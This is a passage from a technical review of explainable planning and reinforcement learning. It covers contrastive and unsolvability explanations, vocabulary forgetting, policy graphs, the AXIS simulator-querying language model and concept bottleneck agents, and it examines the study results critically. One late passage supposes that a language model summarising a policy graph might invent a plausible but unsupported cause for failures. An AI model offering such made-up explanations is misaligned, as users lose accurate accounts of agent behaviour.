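| Rover | 192.83 | 10.87 | 11.42 | 204 s | 49 s |
| Satellite | 62.73 | 43.27 | 43.88 | 19 s | 6 s |
| Woodworking | 154 | 28.62 | 30.41 | 25 s | 12 s |
| Sokoban | 220.69 | 136.41 | 141.93 | 9 s | 5 s |

The greedy explanations had a cost at most about 7% above the minimum. The greedy method saves time only when there are several foils, because it first works out which foils each detail refutes. For a single foil in the rover domain, it took 19 seconds and the optimal search took 8.

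How much detail the user can skip varies widely by domain. In the rover domain, the explanation with the fewest changes has about 6% of the changes in a full account. In Sokoban it has 62%, and an explanation with 136 changes is long even if it contains only two or three predicates. The number of changes is also a crude measure of difficulty, since one unfamiliar idea may be harder to understand than ten familiar ones.

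### Does less detail help people?

The journal article adds a study with 28 students, who played a version of Sokoban with the same unstated switch rule as in the comparison with saliency maps. They knew which actions they could choose but not what the actions did or required. An explanation appeared whenever a student tried an invalid action. Half the students saw the complete state, all the failed preconditions and the full model. The other half saw the same kinds of information, but only for one randomly chosen failed precondition, plus any from earlier failures.

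| | Full detail | Less detail |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to finish | 200.9 s | 163.5 s |
| Overall workload | 10.1 | 8.4 |
| Mental demand (part of workload) | 2.9 | 1.4 |

The workload scores come from NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire that combines six kinds of burden. Mental demand accounts for most of the difference, which fits the idea that irrelevant detail takes effort to process. But the article reports no significance test, and each group had only 14 people. The study also doesn't test the search for the least demanding explanation, because the program picked the precondition at random. The study compares a little information with a lot, and the students never proposed foils of their own.

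### Foils that cost more, and users who are wrong

A foil may work but cost more than the agent's plan, as when a robot could lift a heavy block but only with great effort. If the user's view lacks the proposition "heavy", the reduced model assigns the action its lowest possible cost. Adding details can then only raise a foil's apparent cost, so the program can keep adding them until the foil costs more than the plan.

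The greedy method no longer works here, because some details refute a foil only in combination. Suppose the plan costs 14 and the foil seems to cost 10, but two hidden facts would each add 3. Together they raise the foil's cost to 16, which refutes it, but the greedy method scores each fact separately and gives both a score of zero foils refuted. The program therefore has to search through combinations of details, which took between 7 and 10 seconds on average in small versions of four planning domains.

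The basic method also assumes that the user's view is incomplete but not false, which is often untrue of real users. In the journal article, the program avoids this assumption by treating every proposition in the planner's model as a possible gap and starting from a view that contains none of them. For each proposition it selects, it tells the user whether the proposition is true at the start, whether the goal includes it, and which actions need it or change it. This full account replaces any false beliefs the user had about the proposition. If the foil fails on those facts alone, it fails regardless of the user's other mistakes.

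The answers may become much longer because they include things the user already knows. The guarantee also covers only the foil. A user who wrongly thinks that the way to the lander is blocked will learn why the direct route fails, but may still believe that the rover's own plan will fail too. The user's beliefs must still be about propositions in the planner's model.

### When there is no plan at all

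Sometimes the system must explain why no plan can meet the user's request. Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues (2019), in *Why Couldn't You do that?*, describe a taxi service that refuses to carry a passenger and three friends in one car and offers two cars instead. A formal proof that no plan exists would be enough for another computer, but the passenger needs to be told that new city rules allow only two passengers in a taxi.

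Their program finds such an answer in three steps. First, it looks for the least detailed view in which the task is still impossible. It then moves up one level, to a less detailed view where the task seems possible, and looks for landmarks, which are conditions that every successful plan has to bring about at some point. It can't look for them in the more detailed view because there are no successful plans there. Finally, it returns to the more detailed view and tests the landmarks in order until it finds one that the agent can't achieve after achieving the earlier ones.

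In the paper's example, a rover has to cross a grid, and the user doesn't know that rocks block some of the cells. Every plan that succeeds without the rocks takes the rover through cell (5, 4), which the rocks make unreachable. The explanation reveals the rocks and identifies reaching that cell as the first necessary step that fails. Necessary steps like this, called landmarks, stay necessary when the rocks are added, because any plan that worked with the rocks would also work without them, so it would have to pass through the same cell.

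Users can also impose conditions on the plan, such as avoiding a certain route, and these can make an otherwise possible task impossible. The program turns the condition into a finite-state machine that tracks whether the plan has obeyed it so far, and adds the machine's states to the planner's model as extra propositions. A complete foil is then a condition that allows only one plan. Conditions are useful because most people would find it easier to state a preference than to write out a whole alternative plan.

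The researchers showed people on Mechanical Turk a conversation in which one person asks for a different delivery plan and the other has to explain why it is impossible. In the first study, 37 of 39 people preferred an explanation containing the failed landmark, with or without one example of a failing plan, to a list of three failing plans. In the second, the alternative was a single failing plan, and 75.4% preferred an explanation with the landmark. But in that study, two of the three options included the landmark, so people choosing at random would have picked one of them 67% of the time, and with about 60 participants the difference could easily be due to chance. Both studies measured only which explanation people preferred.

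As with ordinary foils, not knowing the user's view made little difference to the answers. Explanations needed the same number of changes on average in four of the five test domains and slightly more in the fifth (13 instead of 12). The rover problems took about 365 seconds with the user's view unknown and 339 seconds with it known. But the lattices in these tests held at most ten views on average.

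### When the user doesn't know the words

Each of these explanations adds a proposition from the planner's model that the user has to understand. "Battery above 75%" is easy to follow, but many of a robot's propositions aren't. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations*, demonstrated the problem with a robot that puts away groceries. The robot can't find a way to pick up a jar of sugar that would let it place the jar on a high shelf, so it plans to ask a person for help. In its full model, the reason involves the position of the gripper and the path of the arm.

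When a novice asks why the robot doesn't finish the job alone, the robot says only that the shelf is out of reach. When an expert suggests gripping the jar lower down, the robot explains that this grip would make it hit the table. It can give both answers because its designers added a simpler proposition, "reachable", which combines the conditions on the gripper and the arm.

In the journal article, designers can set the order in which the program presents such details. A detail lower in the lattice gets a penalty proportional to the cost of everything the user would normally hear before it, so the program chooses "reachable" over a statement about arm paths when either would refute the foil. The designer still has to guess which ideas users will find simple.

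Vasileiou and Yeoh, in *PLEASE* (2023), ask for less information about the user's view. Their program needs a list of terms the user knows and any user beliefs the system is confident about, though there may be none. A user can know a term without knowing its role in the task. For example, most people know what "move" means without knowing what a particular robot needs to move.

The program starts from an ordinary explanation, which is a set of statements from the system's model that together imply the fact being explained. It then removes unfamiliar terms through an operation called forgetting. To forget a term, it combines each statement that contains the term with each statement that contains its negation, keeps the results and deletes the originals. It leaves statements that don't mention the term unchanged.

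One of Vasileiou and Yeoh's examples has four statements, which could read as follows (the rover story is invented):

1. A storm is coming.
2. The battery is low.
3. If the battery is low, the rover is in safe mode.
4. If a storm is coming and the rover is in safe mode, it returns to base.

If the user doesn't know the term "safe mode", the program combines the last two statements into "if a storm is coming and the battery is low, the rover returns to base". The user gets three familiar statements instead of four, and they still imply that the rover returns to base. This works in general because forgetting a term preserves every conclusion that doesn't mention it.

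Forgetting a detail can't replace it with a distinction the user needs, however. In the Zelda variant, an explanation of a failed attack might be "the sword is spent, and an attack with a spent sword fails". If the program forgets "spent", only "the attack fails" remains. A user who knew that Link had already swung his sword could get a better answer. The program could combine "if he has swung it, it is spent" with "an attack with a spent sword fails" to get "if he has swung it, the attack fails".

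Vasileiou and Yeoh recognize that forgetting too much can reduce an explanation to "it happened because it happened", so their program forgets only enough terms to bring the explanation under a length limit. This avoids some empty answers, but unfamiliar terms can remain if the explanation is already short enough. A limit on the number of unfamiliar terms would suit the purpose better. Length is also an unreliable guide because forgetting can make an explanation longer. If a term appears in three statements and its negation in three others, forgetting it can replace those six statements with nine.

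In tests on twelve planning problems, forgetting terms took little time compared with finding the original explanation. On the largest problem about storage depots, the program took about three minutes to cut an explanation from 26 statements to 21 by forgetting five terms. The cut was roughly a fifth because the researchers had set a limit of 80% of the original length.

They also ran a study in which 120 people read about a robot that moved to a place on a grid and unexpectedly sent data to its base. Random Greek letters replaced some terms in the robot's explanation, and participants learned what one, two or three of the letters meant. Half of them then read an explanation that used only the letters they knew, and the others read the original. Everyone rated the explanation they read on seven questions, with a top score of 5.

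| Letters explained | "Helped me understand": personalized | "Helped me understand": original | Questions with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.90 | 2.65 | 7 of 7 |
| Two | 4.45 | 2.60 | 7 of 7 |
| Three | 3.60 | 2.70 | 3 of 7 |

Unsurprisingly, people rated an explanation poorly when it contained symbols nobody had explained to them. Personalization helped less when people knew three letters, mainly because the personalized explanation scored lower. Three newly learned symbols may have been hard to keep in mind. The original explanation's average score on this question barely changed, even though people knew more of its terms, so being able to look up a term may not be enough to follow an explanation that uses it. Participants rated their own understanding but weren't tested on it, so the study can't settle this.

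### When the user knows the words but can't follow the reasoning

Sreedharan and colleagues' 2025 work on model simplification is for users who have all the facts but can't do the reasoning. Their example is a robot chef that can't bake a cake. The robot's full model includes its arm movements and the chance that something slips, so it is far too complicated for a person to check. But the robot can't even make the batter, because it doesn't have a whisk.

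The program simplifies the model step by step. It can drop the limits on the arm's movement, then the element of chance, and then everything after the batter. This leaves a small model in which mixing requires a whisk and there is no whisk. The user also gets a witness, here an example run in which the robot tries to make the cake and fails at the mixing step.

A simplification is sound for a claim if the claim is true in the full model whenever it is true in the simplified one. The claims here are limits on how likely the agent is to succeed or how efficiently it can do so. For example, a model that ignores slips and arm movements makes the robot seem more capable than it is, so if the robot can't make batter in that model, it can't in the real kitchen either.

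The lattice method and the newer method, model simplification, can arrive at the same explanation. The lattice method starts with the least detailed view and adds details until the foil fails, whereas model simplification starts with the full model and removes details for as long as the claim stays true. The lattice method tries to minimize the number of changes to the user's model, while model simplification aims to minimize the time a person would need to check the claim. Nobody can calculate that time exactly, so Sreedharan and colleagues use substitutes, such as how long an automated reasoner takes and which simplifications people preferred in a study.

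Soundness guarantees that claims about what the agent can't do are true, but it doesn't cover claims about what the agent could do if things were different. In the simplified kitchen, only a whisk is missing, so a user may buy one and then find that the robot still can't reach the bowl, because the explanation left out the arm. Sreedharan and colleagues require the system to label every simplified model as a simplification and, where possible, say how it differs from the full one.

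## Summarising behaviour with graphs and with language models

Choosing which details to tell a user requires a symbolic model of the task, which most trained agents don't have. But anyone who can run an agent can record what it does, and a policy graph summarizes those recordings. To make one, a program groups the states the agent visited, labels each group, and draws an arrow from one group to another if the agent moved between them in that direction. Each arrow shows which action the agent took and how often that action led to the second group. The graph covers only what the agent did, whereas capability descriptions learned by querying an agent also cover what else it could do.

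Mountain Car, a standard test problem for learning agents, shows why such a summary can help. A car at the bottom of a valley has to reach a flag on the hill to its right. It can accelerate left, accelerate right or not accelerate, and it can't build up enough speed by accelerating right all the way. *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) presents a policy graph of an agent that had learned to solve the problem. Near the bottom, the agent switches between its three actions to build up momentum. Once the car is high on the left slope, the agent stops accelerating and lets it roll down and up the other side. For the group of states "high up on the left slope and moving left slowly", the graph shows that the agent never accelerates, needs about 47 more steps and has a 0% chance of failure.

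### Three ways to form the groups

Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, wanted people who work with a robot to be able to ask about its behaviour, since reading its control code may not tell them much. Their method uses predicates similar to the user concepts in the Zelda game. If someone asks when the robot takes a certain action, the program collects the states in which the robot takes that action and looks for a short logical formula that covers them.

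Liu and colleagues found two problems with this method. The time and memory needed to shorten the formula grow exponentially with the number of predicates. The description also omits any predicate that is false of even one state in the group. In a task where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the method produced no description for one of the groups.

Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, use the agent's value function, which estimates how much reward the agent can still expect from a state. Their program first sorts the recorded states by the action the agent takes in them. It then gives each yes-or-no feature of the states in a group a score:

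importance = (v₀ − v₁) · √(p₀ · p₁)

Here v₀ and v₁ are the average values of the states where the feature is false and true, and p₀ and p₁ are the shares of such states in the group. The program finds the group and feature with the score furthest from zero, splits the group by that feature, and repeats this until no score is larger than a chosen limit ε.

A feature's score therefore depends on how common it is as well as on how much it matters. Suppose a feature changes the average value by 1. Its score is 0.5 if it is true in half the states, 0.4 if it is true in 20% of them, and only about 0.1 if it is true in 1%. Topin and Veloso say that when the program stops, changing one feature shouldn't change the expected value by more than ε. But √(p₀ · p₁) is never more than one half, so a difference of up to 2ε can always remain inside a group, and a larger one can too if the feature is rare.

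Their graphs stay small. In a simulated production task, where the agent has to make some items before it can make others, each additional item doubled the number of states, but the number of groups grew less than in proportion to the number of items, even when there were more than a billion states. The graphs predicted the agent's later actions correctly when every action had a fixed result. When results depended on chance, the predictions got steadily worse the further ahead they went. These tests didn't involve people.

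CAPS (Comprehensible Abstract Policy Summaries), the program by Liu and colleagues, groups states by clustering. It takes at most 500 recorded steps, adds artificial data spread evenly over the possible values, and trains a decision tree (a branching series of simple tests) to separate the real data from the artificial. The regions where real data are dense become the groups. The data include the agent's action and the estimated value of each state, which helps separate states that look alike but that the agent treats differently.

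Cutting the tree off earlier gives fewer, larger groups. CAPS cuts at the level with the lowest sum of three terms: the error in the graph's predicted values, the uncertainty about which action the agent takes in each group, and a penalty for the number of groups.

CAPS then labels the groups with the user's predicates. A predicate goes into the label if it is true in more than a set share of the group's states. One exception no longer removes it, but the label may now be false for some of the states it covers. CAPS joins predicates that exclude each other, such as "moving left" and "moving right", with "or". It joins other pairs with "and" if they are strongly correlated and with "or" if they aren't. Some labels are rather vague, such as one in the pole-balancing task that describes the cart as moving either left or right.

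CAPS labels its groups after forming them, so gaps in the user's vocabulary don't affect the grouping. In the single-charge sword variant, CAPS might put charged and spent swords in separate groups, since the agent's prospects differ. The two groups would have the same label but lead to different outcomes, which would be confusing but would let the user see that something was missing. A program that groups states by the user's concepts would merge the two and remove that clue.

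### How well people read the graphs

Liu and colleagues tested CAPS on 163 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker saw one picture of the car in Mountain Car and predicted the agent's next action. Most also had a policy graph and first had to find the group that matched the picture. The researchers then told them the right group before asking about the action.

| Graph shown | People | Right group | Right action | Both right |
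|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | – | 3% | – |
| Groups split by value function, no text labels | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Groups from an older clustering method, with pictures | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

The figures for CAPS and the next best method are 80% and 10% in the paper's abstract, but 70% and 16% in its results. The advantage is large either way, but much of it probably comes from the labels. The other two graphs had no text, and it is hard to match a picture to a group that nobody has described. Testing whether CAPS also forms better groups would have required labelling all three graphs in the same way.

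Workers without a graph scored 3%, which is lower than they would have scored by guessing among the three actions. The researchers chose Mountain Car because the agent's behaviour goes against most people's intuition, so people can learn more from a graph here than they could if the agent behaved as expected.

CAPS can also show what would happen if the agent acted differently. It marks as critical the 10% of groups in which the agent is most certain what to do. It then forces the agent to take a different action in a critical group and lets the agent continue as usual. The user sees how many steps the agent now needs and how likely it is to fail.

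In a second study, students at Wake Forest University rated their confidence in understanding the agent before and after using this feature. According to the abstract, confidence rose for 68.2% of users, but in the detailed results it rose for 47.7% of 44 people for Mountain Car and 29.4% of 51 for a simple grid world. It fell for 18.2% and 19.6% respectively. In the grid world, 31 of the 51 had started at the highest level that appears in the results, so they had little room to improve. The study had no comparison group, so the changes might also come from spending more time with the task. After seeing the graph, over 90% of participants gave the right failure probability and next action in both tasks, but the graph contained those answers.

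### When the percentages depend on where the agent starts

Topin and Veloso point out that the percentage on an arrow holds for a randomly chosen state in the group, but may be wrong for a particular state. This matters when a group combines states that should have been kept separate.

In a constructed example from the single-charge sword variant, a graph has one group for all states where Link is beside Ganon and Ganon is alive, whether Link's sword is charged or spent. Each of 100 recordings stops after Link reaches Ganon and attacks once. His sword is charged in 80 of them, and he defeats Ganon every time. It is spent in the other 20, and his attack does nothing. The graph therefore shows that attacking defeats Ganon 80% of the time.

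Later, the same agent starts most of its games from a saved position in which the sword is already spent.

| | Sword charged | Sword spent | Attacks that succeed | Figure on the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded games | 80 | 20 | 80% | 80% |
| Later games | 20 | 80 | 20% | 80% |

The agent's policy and the rules of the game are the same as before. Only the mix of starting states has changed, and the 80% depended on that mix:

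0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 0% = 80%

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 0% = 20%

A user with the old graph expects Link to win four games in five, but Link wins only one in five. Redrawing the graph from new recordings would correct the percentage, but the user still wouldn't know which games Link will lose.

The usual test of a policy graph wouldn't detect this problem. Liu and colleagues measure fidelity, the share of steps in which the agent takes the action the graph predicts. By this measure, CAPS roughly matched or beat the two older methods in four of five tasks. But in the sword example, the agent attacks in both states, as the graph predicts, so fidelity there is 100%.

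*Towards Explainable Agent Behaviour* (Gimenez-Abalos, 2024) describes a more demanding test. A program uses the policy graph to control a copy of the agent, and a gap in performance between the copy and the original suggests that the graph's explanations are unreliable. The copy would attack Ganon whenever the original does and win just as often, so there would be no gap here either.

Both tests work better when the missing distinction affects the agent's choice of action. If a graph of single keystrokes leaves out which way Link is facing, it merges states that need different keys, and a copy that follows the graph will often press the wrong one. Gimenez-Abalos reports a similar effect in tasks where an agent has to cooperate with a simulated human. Explanations became less reliable when the graph left out information the agent needed to cooperate.

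A tester could use a simulator to repeat the attack from each recorded state. The graph could then show the range of success rates across states, here from 0% to 100%, next to the average. The range doesn't depend on how often the agent visited each state, so changing the starting positions wouldn't change it, as long as the recordings included both kinds of sword.

### A language model that queries a simulator

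A policy graph may contain the answer to a user's question, but the user still has to find it. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* describes AXIS (Agentic eXplanations via Interrogative Simulation), a system that instead answers a particular question. A language model chooses what to simulate. The researchers tested AXIS on simulated traffic.

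The language model can use four kinds of query. A "what" query looks up what a vehicle was doing at a given time. "Remove" reruns the scene without one of the vehicles, and "add" reruns it with a new one. "Whatif" changes a vehicle's manoeuvre from a given time onwards. The model must choose the new manoeuvre from a short list that people wrote, which includes changing lanes, taking an exit and stopping. It has at most ten rounds of queries, and can stop earlier if it judges that it has enough information.

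In one example, a user asks why vehicle 0 moved into the left lane. The model's queries include these:

| Query | Result | Model's interim conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| What was vehicle 1 doing at step 40? | Changing lanes to the right | It was merging into vehicle 0's lane |
| What happens without vehicle 1? | Vehicle 0 stays in its lane | Vehicle 0 changed lanes because of vehicle 1 |
| What if vehicle 0 had kept to its lane from step 40? | Both vehicles continue in the same lane | Staying would have been less safe and less efficient |
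| What was vehicle 2 doing at step 60? | Giving way | Vehicle 2 had no influence |

The final answer is that vehicle 0 changed lanes because vehicle 1 had moved into its path and was slowing it down. The removal query is good evidence for this, since vehicle 0 no longer changed lanes once vehicle 1 was removed. The query about staying in the lane shows what vehicle 0 gained by changing lanes.

The evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion about vehicle 2. The model only looked up what vehicle 2 was doing, and a vehicle that gives way may well influence others by leaving them room. Removing vehicle 1 does suggest that vehicle 2 alone wasn't enough to cause the lane change. To find out whether vehicle 2 played any part, the model would have had to remove it too.

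Even so, the simulations clearly improved GPT-4.1's explanation of the same lane change. Vehicle 1 had cut in front of vehicle 0 and slowed down. With the simulations, GPT-4.1 correctly wrote that vehicle 0 was avoiding vehicle 1 to keep its speed. Without them, it gave the plausible but false explanation that vehicle 1 had moved ahead and created space for vehicle 0.

### How the explanations scored

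The researchers asked up to three questions about each of ten traffic scenarios, which had up to five vehicles each. In five scenarios, every vehicle behaved sensibly. Two contained a vehicle that behaved irrationally, and three contained vehicles hidden from view. Five language models answered the questions, once with AXIS and once with only the initial description of the scene.

Another language model, Claude 3.5, rated the answers in place of human raters. It compared each answer with an expert's explanation and scored its correctness from 1 to 5. It also used the answers to predict the vehicle's goal and next action, choosing from four options for each.

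| Model | Correctness, alone → with AXIS | Goal predicted, alone → with AXIS | Next action predicted, alone → with AXIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

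The researchers report that correctness improved by at least 7.7% for every model and goal prediction by 23% for four of them. These are relative gains, so GPT-4.1's rise from 59% to 73% counts as 23%. The 7.7% minimum is slightly too high, because DeepSeek-R1's score rose by only about 7.2%.

The percentages in the table fit 22 questions per model, which would make GPT-4.1's gain in goal prediction just three more correct answers. Most of these figures have standard errors of about 11 percentage points, so that gain could easily be luck. The more convincing evidence is that four of the five models improved and none got worse, although they all answered the same questions. The results for predicting the next action are mixed, with only two models improving.

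The researchers also selected explanations in a way that favours AXIS. It writes an explanation in every round, and they used the one that Claude rated highest for correctness and for qualities such as completeness and trustworthiness. If ratings vary by chance, the highest-rated of several explanations will tend to outscore a single attempt, even when the explanations are no better on average. A real user would receive the final explanation, not the highest-rated one. An earlier version of *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* notes that the selection ignored the prediction results, so those results should be less inflated than the correctness scores.

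Claude's preferences may also differ from those of the people the explanations are for. It often rated explanations low on satisfaction or completeness because they left out exact times and distances, details many people would find unnecessary. Longer explanations that mentioned more causes seemed to make its predictions worse. The researchers leave a comparison with human ratings to future work.

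### What fluent wording adds

The prediction results help to separate the value of the wording from the value of the simulations. Here are the averages over the five models:

| What Claude received | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 56% | 53% |
| Explanation without simulations | 52% | 53% |
| Explanation with AXIS | 66% | 57% |

Explanations written without simulations were no more useful for prediction than no explanation, even though all of these models write fluently. Any help Claude got came from explanations that used simulation results.

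Wording can still make the same finding easier to understand. A language model could write "another car cut in" for a passenger and "vehicle 1's merge reduced the gap ahead" for an engineer. It can leave out vehicles that don't matter and compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Unlike the earlier methods for answering "why not" questions, it doesn't need a trained classifier for each of the user's concepts.

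A language model can reliably report only the distinctions in the text and simulation results it receives. In an invented example, vehicle 0 changes lanes whenever the car beside it switches on its indicator. The text lists each vehicle's position, speed, heading, acceleration and steering, but not its indicators. When the model removes vehicle 1, vehicle 0 stays in its lane, so the model correctly concludes that vehicle 1 caused the lane change. It may then add that vehicle 0 moved to avoid a collision. The user would then expect vehicle 0 to move aside for any merging car, but it wouldn't do so for one that merged without indicating. The model couldn't test that explanation, because none of its manoeuvres switches an indicator off.

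The language models had similar trouble in the three scenarios with hidden vehicles. In one, a car sees another car stop on a road where it has priority, infers that a vehicle must be crossing behind a building, and stops as well. The researchers had told the models that there might be hidden vehicles, but the models either missed the hidden vehicle or assumed that every other vehicle was hidden. An "add" query could have tested this explanation by placing a car behind the building, but most models concentrated on "remove" and "whatif" queries.

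In the scenarios with irrational drivers, the models mostly ignored the strange behaviour. They seemed to treat every driver as following the rules of the road, and they never tried making a vehicle behave irrationally, though here the queries could have expressed at least part of the relevant difference. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better, but they still couldn't detect an indicator that appears in neither the text nor the simulator.

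A fluent summary can also hide a gap that a graph would show. A language model summarizing the graph of Link's 100 games might write that Link usually defeats Ganon. That is true of the recordings, but it omits that one attack in five failed. The model might also add a reason for the failures, such as that Link sometimes misjudges the distance. Nothing in the graph supports this reason, but it fits the numbers, and a user without a concept for the sword's charge couldn't easily tell that it was made up.

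Good user ratings wouldn't rule out that an explanation skips over a missing distinction. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* warns that subjective judgements of explanations depend heavily on fluency. A fluent explanation with this flaw could score higher than an awkward one stating that the data don't show why some attacks fail.

Printing the query and its result next to each claim about a cause would help. In the lane-change example, the user could then see that the claim about vehicle 1 comes from a simulation without that vehicle, whereas the claim about vehicle 2 comes only from watching it give way. To find the missing indicator, someone would still have to compare the text that the language model receives with everything that vehicle 0 can detect.

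## Building the agent on the user's concepts

The methods described so far leave the agent as it is and translate its behaviour afterwards, so an explanation can omit something the agent relied on. One way to prevent this is to make the agent decide using only the user's concepts. The concept values are then a step in the decision, so anyone who reads them should see everything the choice could depend on. However, the agent can't react to anything the concepts leave out.

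### A bottleneck in a classifier

The idea is an old one that Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived for modern neural networks. One of their models grades arthritis from knee X-rays in two steps. The first part, g, looks at the image and gives a value to each of ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second part, h, receives only those ten values and produces the grade:

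grade = h(g(image))

Here g does the same job as the map f, which turns a system state into the user's description. The concept classifiers behind the "why not" answers also do this job, but the agent they run alongside doesn't use their output, whereas h uses only the output of g.

A radiologist can therefore correct the model using concepts she already knows. If g misclassifies a blemish on the image as a bone spur, she can set the bone spur concept to "absent", and h recalculates the grade. Koh and colleagues stress that such a change shows how the model's output depends on a concept, not what causes arthritis.

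They trained the two parts in three ways and compared the results with an ordinary network. They also did this for photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 concepts such as wing colour.

| How the parts learn | X-ray grading error | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Separately: h learns from true concept values | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| In sequence: h learns from g's finished predictions | 0.418 | 24.3% |
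| Together, with penalties for wrong answers and wrong concepts | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network without concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays. Radiologists use the same ten concepts to assign the grade, so the vocabulary leaves out little that matters. The bird concepts left out more, and accuracy fell. Training both parts together recovered most of the lost accuracy, because g could adjust its concept values to suit the task. But this also meant the values could carry information beyond the concepts they stand for.

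### A bottleneck in an agent

The same design works for an agent that learns from rewards. At every step, g turns the system state into concept values and h picks an action from them, so the policy is h(g(state)). Training minimizes a sum of two terms:

total loss = loss from poor rewards + λ · loss from wrong concept values

A larger λ puts more weight on getting the concepts right. The second term requires someone to label states with their true concepts, and an agent may pass through millions of states during training. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) reduced the number of labelled states to 500 or fewer in three simple tasks and 5,000 or fewer in the Atari games *Pong* and *Boxing*. It alternates between learning concepts and learning to act, so that the labels cover the states the agent reaches as it improves. It skips many near-identical frames and selects states for labelling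 where the predictions of several copies of g differ most. The agents got no less reward than an agent that received the true concepts, but this comparison doesn't measure how much the bottleneck itself reduces reward.

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) compares concept-based agents with unrestricted ones on nine Atari games. The concept-based agents start from a list of the objects on the screen, with properties such as position and size. Fixed formulas then add relations such as distance and speed. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these values, and then a decision tree that imitates the network replaces it. In *Skiing*, for example, the tree steers right in one situation because the left flag is more than 15 pixels away.

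The scores below are averages over three training runs, and higher is better in every game. For the guided agents, the researchers removed concepts they considered unimportant and, in games such as *Kangaroo* and *Skiing*, added rewards for progress.

| Game | Concept agent | Guided concept agent | Unrestricted agent | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 107 | 137 | 102 | 161 |
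| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 | 4.3 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −4,336 |
| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −8.3 |

Without guidance, the concept agents matched or beat the unrestricted ones in every game except *Freeway*, where they scored slightly lower. But the unrestricted agents were a modest baseline. In an older version of *Kangaroo*, with different training settings, the same kind of agent scored 13,297, compared with 790 in this test.

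The concepts were also far finer than most users' own. They were exact positions and distances in pixels, which the program read from the game's memory. Ye and colleagues note that their seven numerical concepts for *Pong* would become 1,848 if each had to be true or false. The scores show that an agent can play well through named concepts, but they are little evidence of how well an agent limited to a few dozen everyday ideas would play.

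The strongest argument for these agents comes from *Pong*, where a player has to return a ball past an opponent's paddle. The decision tree showed that the agent largely ignored the ball and lined up its paddle with the opponent's. This worked because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball, so their heights were 99.6% correlated. When Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible, both the concept agent and the unrestricted agent did no better than random play. Saliency maps of the unrestricted agent had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible. After the researchers removed the opponent from the list of concepts and retrained the concept agent, it could play with the opponent visible or invisible.

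### When the agent lacks a concept

Suppose the Zelda agent had to act on the user's seven concepts, all strictly true or false. Link is next to Ganon, and the agent has no input for the direction Link is facing. If Link is facing Ganon, the agent should press E, and pressing the direction key towards Ganon would move Link into Ganon's cell and lose the game. If Link is facing another way, E does nothing, and the agent first has to press that same direction key to turn him.

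An agent that always presses E is stuck whenever Link starts with his back turned. One that always presses the turning key will turn him and then walk him to his death. An agent can do better by choosing between the two keys at random. If it presses the turning key with probability p and E otherwise, Link will turn after 1/p keystrokes on average, and the next keystroke then wins the fight with probability 1 − p. With p = 0.1, the agent wins 90% of these fights and takes about ten keystrokes to turn Link. With p = 0.01, it wins 99% and takes about a hundred. If Link starts further away and has a clear path, the agent can avoid the problem by walking him straight at Ganon, so that he is already facing Ganon when he arrives.

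Raman and colleagues measured how an agent's performance depends on the number of true-or-false concepts it uses. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, two concepts limited it to a score of 38 on a scale of 0 to 100. With three concepts and tests that were right 95% of the time, it reached 77. The choice of concepts also mattered. When agents used a quarter of the available concepts, choosing concepts that separate states with different action values led to scores 159% higher than the best of three simpler selection methods. Inaccurate tests also lowered scores, and agents whose concept tests were only 85% accurate never scored above 43.

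The *Boxing* scores may show the same effect. The guided agent scored 69.0 and the agent with all the concepts scored 97.1, although Delfosse and colleagues describe their concept agents as at least on par with unrestricted ones in every game. The guidance for *Boxing* had removed the fighters' previous positions and speeds, so the agent would be unable to tell which way its opponent was moving. The researchers didn't test this explanation, but another of their experiments supports it. When they removed all the relations, such as distance, the decision trees did worse in six games, but agents that kept their neural network did worse in only one. A network can work out a distance from two positions, while a decision tree can use only the values it receives.

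### How a missing distinction gets into the numbers

In many concept bottlenecks, g gives each concept a number between 0 and 1, such as its confidence that Ganon is alive, rather than a true-or-false value. These graded values make training easier, but they can also carry information unrelated to the concept, which is called leakage.

In a constructed example, the Zelda agent learns these values while Ganon is alive and next to Link:

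| Link's direction | Value of "Ganon is alive" | What the user reads | Key the agent presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facing Ganon | 0.98 | Ganon is alive | E |
| Facing another way | 0.92 | Ganon is alive | the key that turns Link |

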